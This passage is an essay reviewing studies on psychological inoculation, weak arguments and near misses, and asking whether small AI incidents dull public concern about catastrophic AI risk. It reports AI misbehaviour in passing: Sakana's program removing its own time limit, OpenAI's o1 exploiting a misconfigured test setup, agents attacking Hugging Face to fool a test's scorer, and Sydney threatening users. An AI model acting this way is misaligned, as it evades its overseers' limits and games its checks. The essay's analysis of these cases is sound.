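Guo and colleagues tried to improve on the short lists of techniques that earlier researchers had chosen by judgement. They used a language model to code the persuasion tactics in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages, and sorted the results into 13 groups. Appeals to authority and to emotion were the most common, each in about 65 per cent of the claims. Conspiracy theories, fabrication and appeals to fear tended to occur together.

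They then gave 749 American adults one of five treatments. One treatment was the full briefing, which described the 13 groups, let people practise on three claims, and reminded them that a persuasive technique does not by itself make a claim false. A control group received nothing. Everyone then rated how believable 20 claims were on a seven-point scale. Seven claims were true, and an AI model had written the 13 false ones.

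The full briefing widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points, an effect of 0.15 standard deviations that could easily have been chance. The result was slightly more favourable on a secondary measure, the chance that a person ranked a true claim above a false one, which rose from 76 to 80 per cent. The gap widened by 0.42 points for claims on topics that people said they did not know, but by only 0.04 for familiar topics. Belief in true claims was almost the same in all five groups, so this experiment gave no sign that the training makes people more distrustful in general. An accuracy prompt on its own did not reliably help either.

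The most discouraging result comes from climate research. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues (2023) tested six short inoculations on 6,816 people. Each one warned of misleading information and then added something to help people resist it, such as a description of the agreement among climate scientists, reasons to trust those scientists, or the advantages and drawbacks of climate action. Participants then read 20 real tweets that spread climate disinformation.

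The tweets lowered people's belief in climate change by 0.16 standard deviations and made their feelings towards climate action less positive by 0.33. They also made people worse at recognising disinformation and less willing to put effort into a task with real environmental benefits. The inoculations gave almost no protection against any of this, and all of their effects were below 0.20. Five of the six had made people more motivated to resist persuasion, but that motivation was evidently not enough to protect them.

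This was a hard test, since one paragraph had to protect readers against 20 messages. Most of the paragraphs gave reasons to accept climate science and did not refute the tweets' claims, so the study did not quite test McGuire's main idea. The paragraphs were closer to supportive defences with a warning attached, although that combination had worked better than supportive defences alone in McGuire's experiments.

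In an experiment based on conversation rather than reading, Poonsiriwong and colleagues asked 150 people to plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot. At certain points the chatbot used manipulative tactics, such as flattering them or pushing a particular brand. Without any intervention, people followed the manipulative recommendations 71.7 per cent of the time. Briefing people on the tactics beforehand did not reduce this significantly, but a simple warning at the moment of manipulation reduced it to 53.7 per cent. With about 30 people in each of the five groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the briefings.

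### When the warning may be true

In nearly all of these studies, the researchers knew which items were true and could score participants' answers accordingly. For the catastrophic-risk argument, researchers have no known correct answer to score against. They can measure how many people accept the argument before and after a treatment, but not whether those who reject it have shown good judgement.

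Psychologists who design prebunking regard a general rise in distrust as a failure, but such a rise could be enough to support the claim about AI incidents. If a series of incidents and reassurances taught people to demand more evidence before believing anything alarming about AI, they would become harder to persuade of catastrophic risk. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham note that rejecting a truth can do more harm than accepting a falsehood. For example, people who refuse a COVID-19 vaccine endanger themselves and others, while people who believe that phone masts cause the disease may at worst damage some masts. Disbelieving a sound warning about AI could also do more harm than believing a false one.

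But general distrust would also affect reassurances. "The incident was contained" usually comes from a company with an interest in people believing it, and a public warier of claims about AI should doubt it too. For small incidents to make the public resist warnings of catastrophe, they would have to make people warier of frightening statements than of comforting ones. Studies that sort their items into true and false cannot show whether that happens.

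Technique-based prebunking might produce that one-sided distrust more directly. Go Viral! teaches players to be wary of fearmongering and fake experts. The catastrophic-risk argument is frightening whatever its merits, and its proponents often cite researchers who share their concern. Someone who has learned to treat fear and appeals to authority as signs of deceit might dismiss the argument without considering its reasoning, especially if she knows little about the subject. Guo and colleagues added their reminder to prevent this kind of mistake. One language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, lowered its average rating of true claims from 5.26 to 4.82 out of 7 when given the list of techniques without the reminder. The human participants did not make this mistake, with or without the reminder.

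Most reassurance after an AI incident is much narrower than this because it addresses one worry about one event. The critics who dismissed the Hugging Face reports as marketing came closer to teaching a technique, because they gave the public a reason to discount the next warning too.

The average effects in these studies are probably larger than the effect a real incident could have. Psychologists choose the weakened attack, write a refutation to match it, and make sure the same people see both, which nobody does for a real incident. An effect smaller than 0.43 could still matter if it reached millions of people, for instance when opinion on a proposed AI law is almost evenly divided.

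## Weak arguments that nobody refutes

In most experiments so far, somebody refuted the weakened attack, but in ordinary life people often hear a bad argument that nobody refutes. For example, a colleague says over lunch that AI will kill everyone because that happened in a film, somebody laughs, and they change the subject.

Some writers think that hearing a weak argument for something is enough to make people dismiss a stronger one. If they are right, the claim about AI incidents does not need its second premise, that people accept a reassurance. A small incident might make the public dismiss warnings of catastrophe even if nobody explained the incident away.

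### How the idea became looser

The blog post *Measles and the Inoculation Effect* stays fairly close to McGuire because it applies the idea only to weak arguments that people can refute. Its author worries that inoculation harms good causes. For example, someone argues that global warming is real by pointing to a hot summer, and a sceptic replies that the winter was one of the coldest on record. By the time a third person presents proper climate data, the sceptic has stopped listening.

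The blogger Scott Alexander (2014) took up the idea in *The Cowpox of Doubt* but dropped the condition that people can refute the weak argument. In his version, a person who hears several weak arguments against a proposition "becomes immune to stronger arguments" against it. His essay helped spread the idea among people in the AI-risk debate, many of whom read him.

His own example still contains a refutation. An atheist tells a Christian that Jesus is a copy of the warrior god Mithras. The Christian checks a history book, finds that this is untrue, and decides that atheists believe silly things. She found the answer herself, like the students in McGuire's experiments who had to write their own refutations. But she also comes away with a low opinion of everyone who argues for atheism, an effect McGuire did not study. That opinion could protect her faith against arguments that have nothing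 to do with Mithras.

Alexander's main worry is broader. He thinks that people who spend their time debunking homeopathy and moon-landing hoaxes may come to believe that all false ideas are obviously false, and so lose the habit of questioning their own. He cites no experiments. McGuire's results are much narrower, because his refutations protected a belief against attacks on that same belief. "Immune" is also too strong, since even the students who received his defenses lost some confidence in their beliefs.

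On LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed AI risk, a related idea is called "idea inoculation". The post that brought the phrase to the site is gone, so its argument is known only from readers' comments. One reader took it to mean that people who hear a complex idea explained quickly or badly remember a distorted version, then later mistake the real idea for that version and dismiss it. Another reader described students who meet a simplified version of a large subject and lose interest because they think they have "got it".

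This process differs from McGuire's. The listener need not have felt any threat or thought of any counter-arguments, because she has mistaken a different argument for one she already knows. For example, somebody who believes that AI-risk researchers are afraid of robots that hate people may hear the argument about systems with slightly wrong aims and think it is the same story. If that is the whole problem, a speaker could solve it by explaining early on how the two differ. It would be harder to win over the Christian in Alexander's example, who has stopped trusting the other side.

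The LessWrong readers did not cite experiments on this either. One pointed out that people also tend to come to favor ideas they encounter repeatedly, so early exposure could make the public either more or less resistant to later warnings.

### Weak arguments alongside a strong one

In *The paradox of argument strength*, Obermaier and Koch (2024) tested whether weak arguments can do harm when nobody refutes them. In four experiments, German participants read a message in favour of a project. For a new railway line, the strong argument was that passengers would save half an hour. The weak ones were that the track would have fewer curves and that the ride would be quieter and smoother. Some participants read only the strong argument, and others read the weak ones first. Everyone then rated the project from 1 to 5.

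| Project | Strong argument alone | Preceded by clearly weak arguments | Preceded by moderate arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural centre | 3.88 | not tested | 4.22 |
| Railway line | 3.75 | 3.47 | not tested |
| Swimming pool | 4.32 | 4.04 | not tested |
| Health check | 3.56 | 3.11 | 4.07 |

Clearly weak arguments made the message less persuasive in all three experiments that used them, while moderate ones made it more persuasive. The researchers had meant the cultural-centre arguments to be weak, but readers found them fairly good, which led the researchers to notice the difference. They then correctly predicted both results for the health check, although each group had only 36 to 45 people.

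Obermaier and Koch suggest that readers form an average impression of a message rather than adding up its arguments. If so, a campaigner who lists every possible reason to fear AI could be less persuasive than one who gives only the best. But the experiments are less informative about someone who hears a weak argument from one person and a strong one from another months later. In the experiments, one speaker made all the arguments in a single message, about local projects and a medical check-up that participants had little reason to care about. The strong argument also kept much of its effect. Support for the railway averaged 2.70 among people who read only the weak arguments, and 3.47 among those who read the strong one as well.

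Research on conspiracy theories offers better evidence on arguments heard at different times. For *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) recruited Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. In the second of two experiments, some participants discussed the theory with an AI model that argued against it with evidence, while others chatted with the model about something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by 14.6 points out of 100 in the first group and by 1.4 in the second.

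Before these conversations, participants reported how many arguments against their theory they had already heard and whether those arguments were weak. The number of arguments they had heard made no detectable difference to how far the AI model shifted their beliefs, and the data fitted "no difference" about twelve times better than the alternative. So merely having heard opposing arguments does not seem to have made these people more resistant.

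People who thought the earlier arguments were weak did move less, as Alexander would expect. The model's effect was about 3.5 points smaller for each standard deviation higher they scored on that question. But someone determined to keep a belief will probably call every argument against it weak, and will also resist the next one. The statistical evidence for the relationship is also weak. By one of the team's own tests, the data were about equally likely with or without it. Even if the relationship is real, it is far from immunity, because people one standard deviation above the average would still have moved by nearly ten points.

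In their first experiment, Costello and colleagues also told the model to persuade some people without evidence or reasoning. Belief fell by 3.8 points in that group, compared with 10.9 among people given the usual factual arguments, so the weak case had a small effect but did not backfire. The researchers did not then give the same people a strong case, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the weak one had made them harder to persuade with a strong one.

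### What resisting an argument does to confidence

An argument can leave a person's opinion unchanged but make them hold it more or less firmly. The psychologists Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty studied this in experiments that began in 2002. According to their explanation, summarised in *Meta Cognition and Resistance to Political Persuasion*, people notice that they have resisted persuasion and infer that their view must be right. They then hold it with more confidence, act on it more consistently, and are harder to persuade next time. Vogel and Wanke note in a textbook on attitudes that the attitude itself does not change.

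This gives the looser idea little support, because the effect depended on the kind of attack. In the 2002 experiments, people became more certain after resisting an attack they believed was strong, but their certainty did not change when they believed it was weak. That is reasonable, since resisting a poor argument is little evidence that a belief would survive a good one. In later experiments, certainty rose after people argued against a message from an expert, but not after they argued against one from somebody with little expertise. The effect also appeared mainly in people who had thought hard about the message.

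This evidence suggests that the remark about Mithras would not strengthen the Christian's faith, but that successfully defending it for an hour against a good philosopher might. Likewise, people who laugh off a colleague's film plot probably won't become more confident that AI will stay under control. They might become much more confident if they heard a leading AI scientist argue that AI could cause a catastrophe and thought they had found the flaw in the argument.

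The weak objections that McGuire refuted still protected his students, so the protection probably came from something other than greater certainty, such as the answers the students had read or a motive to look for more. A weak argument that nobody refutes gives people no answers to read, and it may be too weak to motivate them to look for any.

People who resist a message can also become less certain of their opinion. In 2006 Tormala, Petty and Joshua Clarkson reported four experiments in which this happened to people who thought they had defended their opinion badly, for example because they could think of only weak arguments against the message. These people were also easier to persuade afterwards. Much of the public may be in this position after an AI incident. Someone may still believe that people can control AI, notice that she cannot say why, and so be more open to the next warning.

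Greater certainty does not always protect an opinion, either. *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) argues that certainty amplifies whatever effect an attitude already tends to have. Someone with mixed feelings about AI might therefore become surer of those feelings without becoming harder to persuade.

### When weak evidence lowers belief

Weak evidence for a claim can leave people believing the claim less than if they had never heard the evidence. Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman, then at Brown University, published experiments on this in 2011 and called it the *weak evidence effect*.

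*Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, a LessWrong post about their work, reproduces one of the questions. Participants estimated how likely it was that hybrid and electric cars would make up at least a fifth of American cars by 2025. Some of them first read that a bill passed by the Senate gave buyers a $250 tax credit. They gave lower estimates than people who had not read about the credit, even though a separate group rated it as evidence in favour.

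The effect also appeared with a real upcoming event. *The ''Weak Evidence Effect''* (Scharfenberg, 2011) reports a study of 98 people about a month before the 2010 American midterm elections. Some of them read that the *Denver Post* had endorsed a Republican candidate in Colorado, which made them less inclined to expect the Republicans to take the House of Representatives.

A Brown University press release (2011) described such judgements as "defying logic". Fernbach's team thought that a weak cause distracts people from other causes that could produce the same result. Someone thinking about a $250 credit sees that it won't transform the car market and forgets about fuel prices or better batteries.

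In the comments on *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, several LessWrong readers suggested that the participants might have been reasoning well. People who make a claim usually offer their best evidence for it, they argued, so if that evidence is poor, there is probably nothing better. One reader objected that reasoning this way would mislead people when nobody has picked the evidence to win an argument, as when it comes from a scientific study.

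This gives a way to test the two explanations. If people are distracted, their opinion of the speaker should not matter. If they are drawing an inference, weak evidence should backfire only among those who expected the speaker to produce the strongest evidence available. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested this with a game that 723 people completed.

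The game has five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long. A judge has to decide whether they average more than five inches. One contestant wins a reward if the judge says "longer" and the other if the judge says "shorter". Both can see all the sticks, and each may show the judge one. Participants first said which sticks they expected the contestants to show, then played the judge.

Suppose the contestant who wants "longer" shows a six-inch stick. If she picked it at random, the other four should average about five inches, so the average of all five is about 5.2 and the evidence slightly favours her. But if she picked her longest stick, the other four are shorter than six inches. If every length was equally likely to begin with, they should average about 3.5, which brings the overall average down to 4 and makes the same stick good evidence against her.

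Two thirds of the participants expected contestants to show their strongest stick. After seeing weak evidence like this, they gave an average rating of 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral and 100 meant full agreement with the contestant. The remaining third averaged 50.1. The evidence backfired only among people who had reason to infer from its weakness that the contestant had nothing stronger.

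Barnett and colleagues measured these expectations rather than manipulating them, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Less attentive people, for instance, might give odd answers in both halves of the game. The mathematical model in which listeners reason about the speaker's motives also fitted the data better than models that leave motives out, but the advantage was small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. The game shows that such an inference can produce the effect, but not that Fernbach's participants, who had no contestant to think about, made it.

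People draw a similar conclusion from faint praise. If a professor's reference for a student says only that he is punctual and polite, an employer will suspect that there was nothing better to say. The psychologist Ulrike Hahn has modelled this mathematically, treating the missing information as part of the evidence. Barnett and colleagues note that the conclusion depends on the professor knowing the student well, since a stranger who had met him once would have nothing else to mention. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) extends the point to research, with a model in which weak evidence for a claim lowers a perfectly rational observer's belief in it, even if selective reporting of results is the only bias.

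### The same inference with numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes it possible to apply this reasoning to AI. Suppose someone starts with a 30 per cent belief that AI is dangerous, and the worst thing that has happened by now is a small incident. She thinks there was a 0.30 chance of this if AI is dangerous and a 0.45 chance if it is safe. Her new belief is:

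(0.30 × 0.30) / (0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.45) = 0.09 / 0.405 ≈ 0.22

The incident has lowered her belief from 30 to about 22 per cent. Now suppose she thinks that dangerous AI usually fails in small ways first, so that the chance of a small incident is 0.80 if AI is dangerous. Everything else stays the same:

(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.45) = 0.24 / 0.555 ≈ 0.43

The same incident has now raised her belief to about 43 per cent. Her belief rises if she thinks a small incident is more likely with dangerous AI than with safe AI, falls if she thinks it is less likely, and stays the same if she thinks the two probabilities are equal. She cannot tell from the incident which figure is right, just as a near miss may show either that the safeguards worked or that they almost failed.

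It may seem odd that the first calculation makes small incidents likelier with safe AI. One way to make sense of this is that the person expected dangerous AI to have done something much worse by now. Her full expectations might look like this:

| Worst event so far | If AI is dangerous | If AI is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing notable | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| A small incident | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| A disaster | 0.50 | 0 |

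Before she hears of any incident, she already knows that there has been no disaster, which alone should lower her estimate from 30 to about 18 per cent. News of the small incident should then raise it to 22. So the absence of a disaster reassured her, and the incident itself was slightly bad news.

Most people already know that AI has not caused a catastrophe, and their beliefs about its dangers should take that into account. If one of them hears about an incident and thinks "if AI were really dangerous, it would have done something worse than this", she is counting the same good news twice. She is right to become less worried only if she learned something new from the incident, for instance that an AI system had a clear chance to do great harm and did not.

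In the table, dangerous AI also has an even chance of having already caused a disaster. The catastrophic-risk argument does not depend on that assumption, because it is mostly about systems more capable than today's. Someone who becomes less worried because today's systems have done only limited damage may be judging the argument by a prediction that few of its proponents have made.

### When it is reasonable to dismiss a weak case

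Rejecting a bad argument is never a mistake in itself, but it can be a mistake to treat the argument's weakness as evidence that its conclusion is false. That inference can be sound if the speaker wants to persuade, knows the subject well, and has had time to make the best case available. If a well-informed campaigner spends an hour arguing that AI could cause a catastrophe and offers nothing better than a film plot, her audience has good reason to think a catastrophe is less likely than they had supposed.

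Even then, a lower belief is different from resistance to later arguments. Suppose the campaigner's performance lowers a listener's belief that AI is dangerous from 30 per cent to 22. She then hears a much better argument, one that she is four times as likely to encounter if AI is dangerous as if it is safe. This should raise her belief to about 53 per cent. She would have ended at 63 without the campaigner, but she still gives the new argument its full weight. A resistant listener would discount it. If she treated the argument as only one and a half times as likely to reach her if AI is dangerous, she would end at about 30 per cent.

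The reasoning behind the weak evidence effect gives her no reason for that discount. She became less worried because she inferred that no better argument existed, but now she has heard one. Likewise, if the contestant in the stick game then produced a nine-inch stick, a sensible judge would stop assuming that the six-inch stick was the longest.

Discounting the second argument could be reasonable if both arguments come from the same person, or from people who rely on the same sources. Someone who has caught a speaker in one false claim should be more careful with the next, especially if she cannot check it herself. The Christian in Alexander's example goes further and applies what she learned from one atheist to all of them.

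It is usually a mistake to doubt a claim as widely discussed as the danger of AI because someone argued for it badly. Thousands of people argue for it, and some will argue badly whether or not it is true, so hearing one of them should barely change a person's belief. Social media makes this mistake easier, because people like to share the silliest arguments from the other side, and a reader who sees mostly those may conclude that the other side has no better ones.

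## Whether a small incident works like a weakened argument

The participants in all these experiments encountered arguments, or evidence that somebody had offered for a conclusion, but an AI incident does not come with a conclusion. People who heard about the attack on Hugging Face had to decide whether it had anything to do with human control of AI, or rely on a journalist's interpretation. The first premise, that a small incident works as a weakened attack, depends on the conclusion they reached.

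### How an event becomes an attack

Suppose a woman sees a headline saying that AI agents have hacked a company. The news will challenge her belief in human control only if she thinks the agents acted without instructions, rather than as tools for criminals, and sees this as a failure of control rather than an ordinary software bug. She also has to think that other AI systems, including future ones, could fail in a similar way.

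If she stops short of any of these, the news may still change her mind about something else. She might conclude that OpenAI is careless but still believe that a careful company could control the same system. If OpenAI then said it had improved its testing, that would answer her doubt about OpenAI. It would not prepare her for an argument that nobody can control such systems, because she has not yet doubted that somebody can.

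A case from 2024 shows how easily people can dismiss an alarming incident once they hear an ordinary explanation. *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an "AI scientist" built by the Japanese company Sakana. The program ran small computing experiments and wrote papers about them. When it ran out of time, it edited its own code to remove the time limit. This sounds like an AI escaping human control, but Jimmy Koppel, who examined the system closely, found a duller explanation. The program's coding tool showed a language model an error and asked for a fix. The error was that time had run out, so the model removed the limit.

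The other case involved OpenAI's o1 model, also known as Strawberry. Testers asked it to hack into a protected file but had set up the test so badly that it could not reach the file. The model found a misconfigured part of the testers' computer and used it to start a new test environment containing what it needed. OpenAI called this behaviour benign and within the range of normal troubleshooting, but added that it showed elements of power seeking.

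OpenAI's comment resembles one of McGuire's refutational essays because it raises a worrying interpretation and also gives a reason not to worry. A careful reader might have felt slightly threatened and then somewhat relieved. But most people never read such documents, and a newspaper may print only the worrying half or only the calming half.

### Inoculation, habituation and near misses

If people did become harder to alarm after a run of incidents, there would be at least two explanations besides inoculation. One is habituation. People who move to a house beside a railway soon stop noticing the trains, although nobody has given them an argument about trains. The other is that people learn from a *near miss*, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. They may decide that the danger was smaller than they had thought, even if nobody tried to persuade them of anything. (False-alarm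 fatigue, in which people stop heeding warnings of events that never come, is different again.)

Writers on workplace safety often discuss these processes together. Verrico and Valentine, in *Safety Theory*, a trade-press article, bring up both habituation and near misses to explain why employees repeatedly do things that are obviously unsafe. For AI it is worth separating them, because they lead to different predictions:

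| Change | Inoculation | Habituation | Learning from a near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reassures the public | Little resistance, except in people who find their own answers | Alarm fades anyway | People grow calmer if they credit the safeguards, but not if they credit luck |
| Similar incidents repeat | Resistance lasts or grows if people keep hearing good answers | Alarm weakens each time, but may recover after a long gap | People usually grow calmer with each harmless outcome |
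| A new kind of incident occurs | Some protection, but less than against a familiar kind | Much of the alarm returns | Calm carries over only if the danger seems to be of the same kind |

The clearest test is to remove the reassurance. If people become just as calm without it, inoculation is probably not the main cause, because their calm does not depend on a refutation. If they become calm only when somebody answers the worry, habituation cannot be the whole explanation. That result would still not prove inoculation, because a statement such as "our safeguards worked" can both refute an argument and change what people learn from a near miss.

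Reactions to a new kind of incident would do less to distinguish inoculation from habituation. In McGuire's 1964 experiment, refuting one set of objections seemed to protect people about half as well against different objections as against the same ones. By analogy, an explanation of why one break-in did little harm should help people stay calm about another break-in, but help less if the next story is about an AI system that blackmails an official. Habituation predicts something similar, since people who no longer notice trains will still notice a fire engine.

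Asking people why they are not worried would also help. Someone whom an incident has inoculated should be able to give a reason, such as that the agents were taking part in a hacking test and were not trying to harm anyone. Someone who has learned from near misses is more likely to say that nothing terrible came of the earlier incidents. A habituated person may have no reason to give and little interest in the question.

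### What people learn from a near miss

Psychologists have studied near misses in much more detail than AI incidents. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager. In one version the manager's mission succeeded, in another it failed, and in a third it would have failed but for good luck. Participants treated the near miss as a success, giving the lucky manager about the same rating as the successful one and rating the manager whose mission failed differently from both.

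In further studies, people who knew about an earlier near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. The situation felt safer to them, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the chance of failure. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the feeling comes from association, while people estimate the probability by following rules. If AI incidents have the same effect, someone might still tell pollsters that AI has a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe but feel much less need to act on it.

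In later experiments on how people interpret near misses, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) used stories about storms that threatened a house, a cruise and an oil rig (*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*). The security writer Bruce Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes their main result that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate later dangers and take more risks.

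But people can also see the same event as a disaster that almost happened. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, gives the example of a house that escapes a mudslide because of how the nearby trees happen to stand. Its owner may decide that the house is in a safe place, or she may realise that only a few trees saved her. Dillon calls the first a "resilient" near miss and the second a "vulnerable" one, and reports that people who see a near miss as vulnerable are more likely to protect themselves against the next hazard than people who see it as resilient.

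According to Sandman (2014), who advises organisations on how to talk about risk, people who learn of a vulnerable near miss take about as many precautions as people who have heard of no near miss. Only a resilient near miss changes their behaviour much, and it makes them less careful. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, found a consistent pattern when they told people about a hurricane threat. People who had heard of an earlier near miss with no bad consequences were less likely to protect themselves than people who had heard either of no near miss or of one with obvious signs of harm. The harmless near miss seemed to work by making people more optimistic in general, and it did not change their taste for risk.

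This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that small AI incidents will serve as warning shots. If the results carry over, describing an incident as a lucky escape may only cancel the comfort that people would otherwise take from it. But a story about a narrow escape from a hurricane tells most people little, because they already know that a hurricane can destroy a house. People may learn more from an AI incident, since many had never heard of AI agents attacking a company against their makers' wishes.

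Most of the evidence also comes from choices in imagined situations. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011), for example, reports that near-miss information made people less likely to buy flood insurance in hypothetical scenarios. People in this line of research heard about a hazard and then decided what to do about it. They did not afterwards hear a strong argument that the hazard was worse than they thought. The experiments therefore show that a harmless outcome can make people complacent, but not that it makes them resist persuasion.

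Not every small AI incident is a near miss, either. Tinsley and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which a good outcome depended on chance, and they exclude last-minute heroic efforts to prevent a crisis. The Hugging Face incident is hard to classify because it stopped partly through the work of security staff and partly because many agents' runs ended. The agents' activity also seems to have been directed at little beyond finding a way to fool their test. People would disagree about whether that narrow aim was good luck or a sign that such agents are fairly harmless.

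When people disagree, it is unclear which view spreads. Dillon notes that people's precautions depend partly on what their neighbours do, and that researchers have not yet studied what happens when some members of a group remember a resilient near miss and others a vulnerable one. News of an AI incident reaches everyone at about the same time, along with both interpretations, so the public is always mixed in this way.

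### When harmless incidents keep happening

A long run of harmless incidents may seem to settle how serious a danger is, while a single one leaves room for argument. Sandman suggests why this affects experts and other people differently. A safety engineer who knows that there is one accident for every hundred near misses will see each new near miss as a warning. An employee who doesn't know the ratio has to estimate it from experience, and after hundreds of near misses and no explosion, he may reasonably decide that the tank is not as close to exploding as the engineer says.

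The number of AI incidents makes this more than a workplace puzzle. Suppose, for the sake of the calculation, that there have been 80 incidents, roughly the number alleged in California's complaint, and that none was a disaster. Someone with no idea how often they turn into disasters could estimate the danger with Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for cases like this:

chance that the next incident is a disaster = (disasters so far + 1) / (incidents so far + 2)

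Before the first incident this gives an even chance of disaster. After 80 harmless ones it gives 1/82, or about 1.2 per cent. She has good reason to worry much less about the next incident than she did about the first.

She has less reason to be calm about the next 80 incidents. By the same reasoning, the chance that all of them will be harmless is 81/161, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 50 per cent. An expert who was sure from the start that one incident in a hundred ends in disaster would put that chance at 55 per cent. The two disagree about what the past incidents showed, but they should be about equally worried if the incidents continue. People who think only about the latest incident will miss this.

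The formula also assumes that future incidents will be like past ones. People who warn of catastrophe reject this assumption, because their concern is with systems that are more capable and harder to stop. A long record of harmless failures by weak systems gives us little evidence of how much damage a stronger system's failure would do.

Sandman presents his account of the two ratios as a hypothesis and knows of no study that tests it. Dillon and Tinsley's 2008 results also fit it imperfectly. If people were estimating a ratio, each near miss should have lowered their estimate of the probability of a disaster, but it mainly lowered their feeling of risk. People grow calmer about real hazards in a similar way, whatever the cause. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* describes earlier research on the Loma Prieta earthquake in California, which found that residents who came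 through the first shock without much damage tended to assume that the aftershocks would do them little harm either. The researchers called this *normalization bias*.

These residents had not necessarily heard any reassurance. If the public becomes calmer about AI in the same way, the claim will be correct about the outcome, but the cause will be the incidents' mild results rather than inoculation.

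### Small accidents that cause wide alarm

In 1979, part of the nuclear power plant at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, failed. Sandman, who worked on the crisis, says that operators made many errors and the plant suffered a lot of damage, but very little radiation escaped and nobody died. The industry concluded that nuclear power was safe, but the public took the accident as a serious example of the technology going badly wrong.

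The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1987 that such reactions depend on an accident's *signal value*, meaning how much people think it reveals about dangers to come. A train crash can kill many people without changing the public's view of trains, because trains are familiar and most people think they understand what can go wrong. But a minor accident with a technology that people dread and do not understand can cause wide alarm, because they see the accident as a sign that something much worse may follow.

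AI does not fit neatly into either group. Many people use chatbots every day and find them helpful or mildly annoying, so they may treat a failure much like any other software fault. But the same people may have little idea how the systems work, and agents that cooperate against an outside company are unfamiliar. A chatbot's mistake about a recipe should therefore have little signal value, while a break-in by several hundred agents could have a great deal.

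If Slovic's account applies, the incident is a strong attack rather than a weakened one. The worry may survive a company's explanation because people are reacting to what they think the event reveals about the whole technology, not to the damage it did. This reaction would be closer to the warning-shot prediction. The alarm might still fade over the years as people become more familiar with the technology, so later incidents could leave the public unmoved even if early ones alarmed it.

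In 2023 Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung published experiments on AI failures in public services, in which people generalised from one AI system's failure to other AI systems more readily than from one person's failure to other people. This suggests that a failure at OpenAI could affect what people think of AI in general, a step in the first premise that might otherwise seem doubtful.

It doesn't help with all the other steps. A system that wrongly refuses somebody a benefit is bad at its job, whereas the agents in July were competent enough to break into another company. People could generalise from the first kind of failure and conclude that AI is too stupid to be dangerous, which would make the catastrophic-risk argument harder to believe without anyone having refuted it.

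### Why AI failures stop seeming frightening

Three Mile Island frightened people partly because they already thought of nuclear accidents as deadly. Alexander argues in his 2024 essay that AI failures stop frightening people once they actually happen. He begins with tests for intelligence. Scientists once thought a machine would have to be intelligent to beat people at chess or to work out what a pronoun refers to in an ambiguous sentence. When computers did these things, people looked at how they worked and decided that the tests had not required intelligence.

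He thinks the same has happened with danger. In 2010 people could easily have listed the signs of a dangerous AI, such as lying to users to achieve its goals, doing things its makers did not want, and editing its own code or hacking its way out of a test. By 2024 AI systems had done each of these in some form. Chatbots made things up, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a reporter it loved him and tried to break up his marriage, and Sakana's program removed its own time limit. Each case had an ordinary explanation, so almost nobody was afraid.

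Alexander imagines a future in which everyone knows that AI systems sometimes try to escape from their computers, and people regard this as one more problem for the cybersecurity department. He admits that he can't say this reaction is wrong in any given case. A chatbot that invents a journal article has not turned evil, and treating it as though it had would be silly. But he worries that if people set aside each failure for good reasons, they may never decide to stop.

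An ordinary explanation for a failure does not make the system safe, so it is a weak reason to set the failure aside. If an AI system ever caused a catastrophe, engineers could probably explain its behaviour too, perhaps as a result of what its training had rewarded. Trying to fool a test's scorer is a fairly ordinary explanation for the attack on Hugging Face, but proponents of the catastrophic-risk argument fear the same kind of behaviour from more capable systems.

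Later events only partly support Alexander. Much of the reporting in 2026 described the incidents as hacks and security breaches, as he predicted. But the attack on Hugging Face also led to an outside investigation and a state lawsuit, which is not how people treat a spreadsheet error. His claim that nothing will seem scary once a real AI has done it was too strong, at least for an incident on this scale.

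The pseudonymous writer Gwern reaches a similar view by different reasoning in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*. He was writing about Bing's chatbot, which called itself Sydney and threatened some users in early 2023. He argues that a warning shot is a conclusion and "not a fact or observation". An incident can only be a warning shot if nothing terrible happened, because otherwise people would call it a disaster. One person can therefore call it a warning while another calls it a minor bug that engineers have already fixed. People who promise to worry about AI after the first warning shot are therefore promising only to worry once something convinces them.

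Gwern also thinks that early failures will look amateurish, because a weak system that tries to manipulate people will do it badly. He compares this to a small child who coldly threatens to kill an adult. The adult laughs, because children nearly always grow up into decent people and this one can do no harm in the meantime. Nobody has the same grounds for expecting the next version of an AI to turn out well. Yet people laughed at Sydney's threats, made memes about it and set its words to music. Microsoft adjusted the program, and users got used to it.

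In Gwern's account, the laughter and the repetition matter more than any answer to the worry, so the process is closer to habituation than to inoculation, with some learning from near misses. He compares the public's reaction to the *normalization of deviance*, in which people in an organisation gradually come to see faults that cause no immediate harm as normal. He notes that investigators of a steel plant explosion usually find many earlier faults that people had ignored.

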